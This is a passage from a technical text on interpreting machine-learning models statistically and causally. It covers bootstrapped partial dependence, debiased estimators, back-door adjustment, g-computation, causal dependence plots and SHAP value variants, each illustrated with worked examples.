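Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, wanted an equivalent of the regression table for any model. Their method bootstraps the slope of the partial dependence curve:

1. Draw n rows at random from the dataset, with replacement.
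2. Train a new model on them.
3. Calculate its partial dependence on a grid.
4. Divide the difference between neighbouring heights by the distance between the grid values.
5. Repeat many times, and use the standard deviation of each slope as its standard error.

This standard error is S itself, so for the same variation between refits it is about a quarter larger than the corrected one above.

The method was checked on 3,000 rows simulated from a linear relationship with four independent features. The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

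| Feature | True coefficient | Linear regression | Slope of its partial dependence | Average slope for boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.015 (0.013) | 1.015 (0.012) | 0.62 (0.28) |
| x₂ | −2 | −2.011 (0.013) | −2.011 (0.012) | −1.55 (0.51) |
| x₃ | 10 | 10.019 (0.013) | 10.019 (0.012) | 8.68 (1.45) |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.001 (0.013) | 0.001 (0.012) | −0.01 (0.10) |

For the regression, the slopes match the coefficients exactly and the standard errors are nearly the same. The slopes have to match for any linear model, so the check confirms the code and the standard errors but doesn't show whether the method is reliable for other models.

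The boosted trees' average slope for x₁ is 38% too small. Cook and colleagues explain that the curves flatten near the ends of each feature's range, which lowers the average. An evenly spaced grid gives those regions as much weight as the middle, where there are more data. An average marginal effect, which averages the slopes over the observed data, would therefore probably be closer to the true slope. The standard errors in that column are averages of the standard errors at individual grid values, so the standard error of the average slope could be smaller.

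*Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* (Cook, Modig and Palmer, 2024) repeats the check on 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa. Both methods give a coefficient on floor area of 0.000235 in log price per square foot, and their standard errors differ by about 2%. The method also reproduces the coefficient of −0.015 on the product of bedrooms and bathrooms, because it varies that column as if it were a separate feature. As we saw with adjusted predictions, a product has no marginal effect of its own, so matching a regression table isn't always desirable.

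The slopes are more useful for smooth models. In a support vector machine trained on the same sales, the premium for an extra 100 square feet of floor area peaks at about 2.5%, for houses of around 2,000 square feet, and falls to about zero above 5,000. The predictions of forests and boosted trees change in jumps, so their slopes are erratic, and Cook and colleagues recommend plotting the partial dependence instead.

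Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 resamples, the analyst has to train 1,000 models, and a curve that would take 200,000 predictions takes 200 million. But the intervals include the uncertainty about which curves and interactions the algorithm finds. If an analyst instead sees a U-shape in a boosted-tree plot and adds a squared term to a linear regression, the regression's usual standard errors leave that uncertainty out.

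### Correcting the bias

Debiased estimators use the model's errors on real outcomes to correct the estimate itself, aiming at the economist's target. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) explains why they are needed. When a flexible model replaces the true function in an average, the excess bias usually shrinks too slowly as the sample grows for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid.

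For the average derivative, the corrected estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [∂f̂/∂x at (xᵢ, zᵢ) + α(xᵢ, zᵢ) × (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, zᵢ))],

where yᵢ is the observed outcome and α is a weight. If x is normally distributed around a mean m(z) with variance σ², the weight is (x − m(z))/σ². Suppose the true slope is 1 and the model's slope is 0.62 everywhere. The outcomes then exceed the predictions by an amount that rises by 0.38 per unit of x. Multiplying these errors by the weights and averaging gives 0.38, which restores the missing part of the slope.

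If a model is overfitted, its errors on the training rows are too small, and a correction computed from them would be too weak. Analysts therefore use cross-fitting, in which each row's prediction comes from a model trained on other rows. For trees, they also need to smooth f̂ before taking its derivative, as Klyne and Shah do.

The average forward marginal effect has a similar correction. If p(x | z) is the density of x among rows with the same z, the weight for a step h is

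p(x − h | z) / p(x | z) − 1.

When the step used to estimate an effect moves many rows to values with few real examples, the model has to extrapolate. A confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in fitting the model then becomes very wide, but an interval that treats the model as fixed does not include this uncertainty.

The weights are unknown in practice, so the analyst has to estimate them too. The corrected estimate converges to the truth if either the model or the estimated weights converge, but a valid interval normally requires both to converge. A common condition is that both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the usual rate for sampling error. With n = 10,000 rows, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. The weights can be hard to estimate well when there are many correlated features.

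Recent work extends the approach to more kinds of data and summaries. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Smooth Functionals of Nonparametric M-Estimands* (2025) is part of a line of research that removes the need to derive a new correction for every quantity. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects in Panel Data with Endogeneity* (2026) covers average derivatives and provides a consistent estimate of their variance, using data that follow the same people or firms over time.

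The height of a partial dependence curve at one value of a continuous feature is harder to estimate, because few rows have x close to that value. *Debiased inference for a covariate-adjusted regression function* (2022) smooths over nearby values and provides pointwise intervals and uniform bands. A pointwise 95% interval is valid at one feature value chosen in advance. With independent errors, intervals at 20 values would all contain the true height only 36% of the time. A uniform band is wider and covers the whole curve at once, so it is the one to use before concluding that a curve has a bump or a U-shape. The fixed-model and refitting bands of Molnar and colleagues are pointwise.

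None of these corrections suits the bank. If its model underestimates the effect of age on default, a debiased estimate is closer to the true effect among borrowers but further from the effect of age on the model's predictions for applicants.

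## When a model's response can be read as a causal effect

An economist with unlimited data could learn exactly how the average outcome varies with x among people who have the same z, and still not know what would happen if someone changed x. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the familiar example of ice-cream sales and drownings. If we raise the sales figure in the data, a model predicts more drownings, but only because both go up in hot weather.

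Partial dependence is a causal effect under the right conditions. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) observe that the formula for partial dependence is the same as back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived to predict the results of interventions.

### The argument and its premises

Pearl writes do(x = a) for an intervention that sets x to a for everybody. The average outcome after this intervention, E[y | do(x = a)], usually differs from E[y | x = a], the average among people whose x already equals a. Back-door adjustment calculates the first from observational data:

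E[y | do(x = a)] = Σ_z E[y | x = a, z] × P(z),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the other features and P(z) is the share of the population with each one. Partial dependence is Σ_z f(a, z) × P(z). The two are equal under three premises:

1. The model predicts well, so f(x, z) is close to the true average outcome for people with those features.
2. The other features block all confounding between x and the outcome.
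3. x does not affect any of the other features.

The second premise is easiest to state with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A back-door path is a route from x to the outcome that begins with an arrow into x, such as ice-cream sales ← hot weather → drownings. Adding temperature to the model blocks this path, because the comparison is then between equally hot days. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the second and third premises as Pearl's two conditions for the adjustment. If all three premises hold, PD(b) − PD(a) is the average change in the outcome when everyone's x goes from a to b.

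Held-out data can test only the first premise. The other two concern how the features got their values, so the analyst has to justify those premises with knowledge of the subject.

Zhao and Hastie try a causal reading of partial dependence with the Boston housing data, taking air pollution as the feature of interest. They argue that pollution is more likely to be a result of the other features, such as industry and distance from the city centre, than a cause of them. The partial dependence of house prices on pollution is nearly flat until pollution is fairly high, and then falls. This is an effect of pollution only if the other features block all confounding, which I doubt because traffic noise, for instance, isn't in the data. Pollution may also affect one of the other features, the share of poorer residents, by driving richer residents away.

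The second example predicts miles per gallon in a dataset of cars. The third premise is plausible for acceleration, which depends on a car's weight and engine. The premise clearly fails for the country of manufacture, because country influences weight and engine size. American cars in these data average about 20 miles per gallon and Japanese cars about 30, but the partial dependence shows a much smaller difference because it compares cars of the same weight and power.

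*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, states that partial dependence shows association, not causation. That is the right default because few datasets clearly satisfy all three premises.

### Testing the premises

Suppose x and z both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome is exactly

y = x + 2z.

A model that learns this formula has a partial dependence on x with a slope of 1. Now suppose that each unit increase in x raises z by 0.5. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) explains that in a linear system, the indirect effect along a path is the product of the effects along it, here 0.5 × 2 = 1. Adding the direct effect of 1 gives a total effect of 2, but partial dependence captures only the direct effect because it holds z fixed.

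The same data could arise if each unit of z raises x by 0.5. The total effect of x is then 1, and partial dependence is correct. But if nobody recorded z, the best prediction from x alone has a slope of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The extra 1 is the influence of z, which is included in the slope for x.

| | Total effect of x | Slope with z in the model | Slope with z left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x affects z | 2 | 1 | 2 |
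| z affects x | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To get the total effect, the analyst has to leave z out in the first case and include it in the second. More data on x, y and z wouldn't help the analyst determine which case applies, because the two cases produce identical data.

The direct effect therefore depends on which other features are in the model. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier of face photographs. If "young" is the only concept in the explanation, its whole effect on the prediction is direct. Adding grey hair and glasses makes part of the effect indirect, and adding every visible physical feature reduces the direct effect to zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases.

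Including a feature that comes after the outcome can also make the partial dependence differ from the causal effect. Suppose y = x + e, and the model includes a later measurement m = y + n, where e and n are independent noise with equal variances. The best prediction is 0.5x + 0.5m, so the partial dependence on x has a slope of 0.5, although the true effect is 1. A disease model that uses the patient's prescriptions as a feature may have this problem.

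As for the first premise, good predictions on ordinary rows are not enough. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2024) simulates a world in which parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise,

S = F − P² + noise.

Higher parental income (P) lowers salary when funding is held fixed, but a random forest trained on these data has a partial dependence on P that increases. This sign reversal is probably another case of the extrapolation problem, because funding closely follows income and the forest had few rows from which to learn the effect of income at a given level of funding.

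Cheng and colleagues ask only whether x is a direct cause of the outcome. They consider the average difference in predictions between x = 1 and x = 0. They assume that the data include every relevant variable, that no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and that the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly. Their theorem states that, under these assumptions and one more technical one, the difference is nonzero if and only if x is a direct cause. The analyst needs to know only that each feature comes before the outcome, not the whole causal graph. For 20 features, that means 20 judgements instead of about 200.

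Half of this theorem needs a correction, because the assumptions don't prevent opposite effects from cancelling, as they did for f = xz. The average difference can therefore be zero even though x is a direct cause. A nonzero difference is still evidence that x is a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues show that false positives can also occur when there are unobserved causes, and they advise against any causal reading if an unobserved cause has no recorded stand-in.

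### Standardisation as g-computation

Averaged differences in adjusted predictions equal PD(b) − PD(a), so the same premises apply to them. Epidemiologists call this calculation g-computation when they use it for causal questions, which require the model to include the confounders. In the vitamin D and bone density example from marginaleffects' *Causal inference with G-computation*, people who take the supplement may also exercise more and eat more calcium, so a simple comparison would include the benefits of exercise and diet in the vitamin's estimated effect.

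Robins introduced g-computation in 1986 for studies that follow people over time, in which earlier treatment can affect later confounders. According to *Causal Inference and Survey Data in Paediatric Epidemiology*, g-computation on data from a single point in time is equivalent to standardisation with the whole sample as the standard population.

*Simulating the impact of greenspace exposure on metabolic biomarkers* applies g-computation to a continuous feature, the greenness around people's homes in San Diego. The analysis sets everyone's greenness to the lowest observed value, then to the 10th percentile, and so on up to the maximum, and compares each result with the first. This is a partial dependence curve evaluated at quantiles of greenness and measured relative to its value at the lowest level.

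The study lists more assumptions than Zhao and Hastie do. Exchangeability means that no confounding remains after adjustment, which is their second premise. Positivity means that every level of greenness includes people with every combination of confounders, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. Consistency, which is easy to overlook, means that a person's actual outcome is the one they would have had if someone had set their greenness to its actual value. Planting trees in a street and moving a family to a leafier street could produce the same greenness but affect health differently, in which case "the effect of greenness" isn't well defined.

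An average marginal effect corresponds to a different intervention, which raises everyone's x by h from its current value. Reading it causally requires the same premises, but positivity is easier to satisfy because each person only needs comparable people whose x is higher by h. The rows in the average also determine whose effect is estimated. In the earlier solar-panel example, the three answers would become the average effects for all houses (1.5), for houses that already have panels (2.5) and for houses that don't (0.5).

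None of these summaries has to be causal. According to marginaleffects, an analyst can report a comparison or a slope as a description of how the model's inputs and outputs are related. But a reader who takes the word "effect" literally may wrongly read that description as a causal claim.

### When nobody knows which came first

Experts sometimes disagree about whether x affects z or z affects x. For example, PFAS are long-lasting industrial chemicals, and people with more PFAS (x) in their blood tend to have more uric acid. Poor kidney function (z) raises both, because damaged kidneys clear less of each from the blood. But PFAS may also damage the kidneys.

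In *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, Ghassami (2026) proves that the averaged difference in adjusted predictions has a causal meaning in both cases. If kidney function comes first, the difference is the average total effect of PFAS. If PFAS comes first, it is a direct effect, which compares high and low exposure with each person's kidney function drawn at random from that of similar people.

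Researchers who treat kidney function as a step on the causal path usually estimate the natural direct effect instead, which holds kidney function at the level each person would have had without high exposure. Ghassami also proves that no single calculation on the data alone can give the total effect in the first case and the natural direct effect in the second. The two calculations agree if the effect of PFAS doesn't vary with kidney function, so here too the disagreement comes from an interaction.

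For 4,287 American adults with an average uric acid level of 5.43 mg/dL, the averaged difference was 0.25 mg/dL (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45). The natural direct effect was 0.10 mg/dL, and its interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.23). Ghassami recommends the first number because its calculation doesn't depend on the disputed arrow, which makes it useful for testing whether PFAS has any direct effect. A regulator who wants to know the total harm still has to settle the dispute, because if PFAS does damage kidneys, neither number includes the resulting uric acid.

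### Causal dependence plots

If x does affect other features, the analyst can let them change with it. This is the idea of a causal dependence plot:

1. Write down a causal model of the features, with an equation for each feature that x influences.
2. For each row, set x to a grid value.
3. Recompute the downstream features, keeping the part of each that its causes don't explain.
4. Run the prediction model on the altered row.
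5. Average over the rows, and repeat for the other grid values.

In the first case in the table above, z = 0.5x + u, so a row with x = 2 and z = 3 has u = 2. If we set x to 4, z becomes 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, and the prediction x + 2z goes from 8 to 12. Partial dependence would leave z at 3 and give 10. The causal dependence plot has a slope of 2, which is the total effect.

In the salary simulation, raising parental income from 0 to 1.5 lowers the salary by 2.25 directly but raises it by 4.5 in total. Loftus and colleagues find that the forest's total dependence rises more steeply than its partial dependence and is closer to the truth. They also use a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others. The predicted level rises with the protein PKA if the proteins downstream of PKA change too, but falls if they stay fixed. ALE and SHAP plots also show a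 fall.

Partial dependence is a special case of these plots, in which the analyst keeps every downstream feature at its observed value. Loftus and colleagues prove that it therefore shows a direct effect, whatever the causal graph. But this is an effect on the model's prediction and not necessarily on the outcome.

The method requires a causal graph, which is demanding, but the graph can leave out the outcome and needs to be correct only for x and the features downstream of it. Sometimes one arrow is enough, as when a model uses both age and age squared and the graph has an arrow from age to its square. The method then recomputes the square when age changes, which is the correction that Williams's diabetes example needed.

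A wrong causal graph gives a misleading plot. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curves for several plausible graphs and shading the range between them. Algorithms that learn graphs from data can supply the candidates but often can't identify the correct one. In a 2023 preprint of the same work, one such algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrow between cell size and cell shape from measurements of breast tumours.

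### True to the model or true to the data

A related dispute is about how to calculate SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. The calculation requires the average prediction when only some feature values are known. One method averages predictions over the unknown features' values in the whole dataset, as partial dependence does. The other uses only the rows that share the known values, as a conditional-average curve does.

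Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the first method. In their example, two 0/1 features are always equal, each value is equally common, and the model is f = x₁. For a row where both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The second method attributes 0.25 to each feature, even though the model ignores x₂. The first method attributes the full 0.5 to x₁.

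Their main argument is that we should distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. Entering a lower weight changes neither the person's actual weight nor the height in the next column. If the outcome of interest is the model's own prediction, all three of Zhao and Hastie's premises therefore hold automatically. The model predicts its own output perfectly, the other inputs block every back-door path, and no input affects another. Overwriting a feature is always a valid intervention on the model's inputs, and it requires no causal knowledge of the world.

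In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the choice depends on the purpose. For a bank's credit model they prefer the first method, which they call true to the model. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, reset them one at a time to the average, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster when they used the first method's rankings.

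This result was almost guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression. For that model, the first method's value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting the feature to its mean. The experiment confirms that the method describes the model, but none of the applicants actually changed a feature.

Their case for being true to the data comes from biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso regression tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so it may drop the wrong ones. The second method spreads credit over the whole group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. However, the first method did about as well with an elastic net, a regression that already spreads credit across correlated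 genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the second method's calculations took six hours.

The credit that the second method assigns reflects correlation, so "true to the data" does not mean "true to the world". The method would give ice-cream sales credit for drownings even if the model used only temperature. It is still useful for listing candidates for a laboratory to test, which is how Chen and colleagues use it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which averages over the values the unknown features would take after an intervention on the known ones. This gives the same answer as the first method when features are correlated only through a common cause. If one feature affects another, it also includes the indirect effect, which the first method omits. Like a causal dependence plot, it needs a causal graph.

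### Auditing a model and advising a person

An auditor who wants to know whether a credit model responds to an applicant's age can overwrite the age column and examine the ICE curves. This doesn't require knowing what causes default. If every curve is flat, the model doesn't use age directly at the rows and values tested.

A model can treat men and women differently even if its partial dependence on sex is zero. Suppose it gives one point for every $1,000 of monthly income and doesn't use sex, and an employer pays women $500 a month less than men for the same work. The women then score half a point lower than the men. A causal dependence plot can still include sex if the causal graph has an arrow from sex to income. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a regulator could supply the graph, since the model's owner may care only about accuracy and the law may permit differences along some causal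 paths and not others.

Advice requires more causal knowledge than an audit, because a person who follows it changes a real feature and not just an entry in a table. If a patient loses five kilograms, their blood pressure will probably fall too, so a plot that varies only weight is likely to understate the fall in the model's predicted risk. To work out the new predicted risk, the doctor needs to know how weight affects the other features.

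The patient presumably cares about the disease, not the score, so the model also has to be right about what causes the disease. Some people in the data may be thin because they are already ill. If the model has no feature for that illness, it may predict a higher risk at low weights, and a doctor who trusted the curve could advise a healthy patient against losing weight. Even if the model includes every confounder, the patient's ICE curve gives the average result for people with the same recorded features, and this patient may respond differently.
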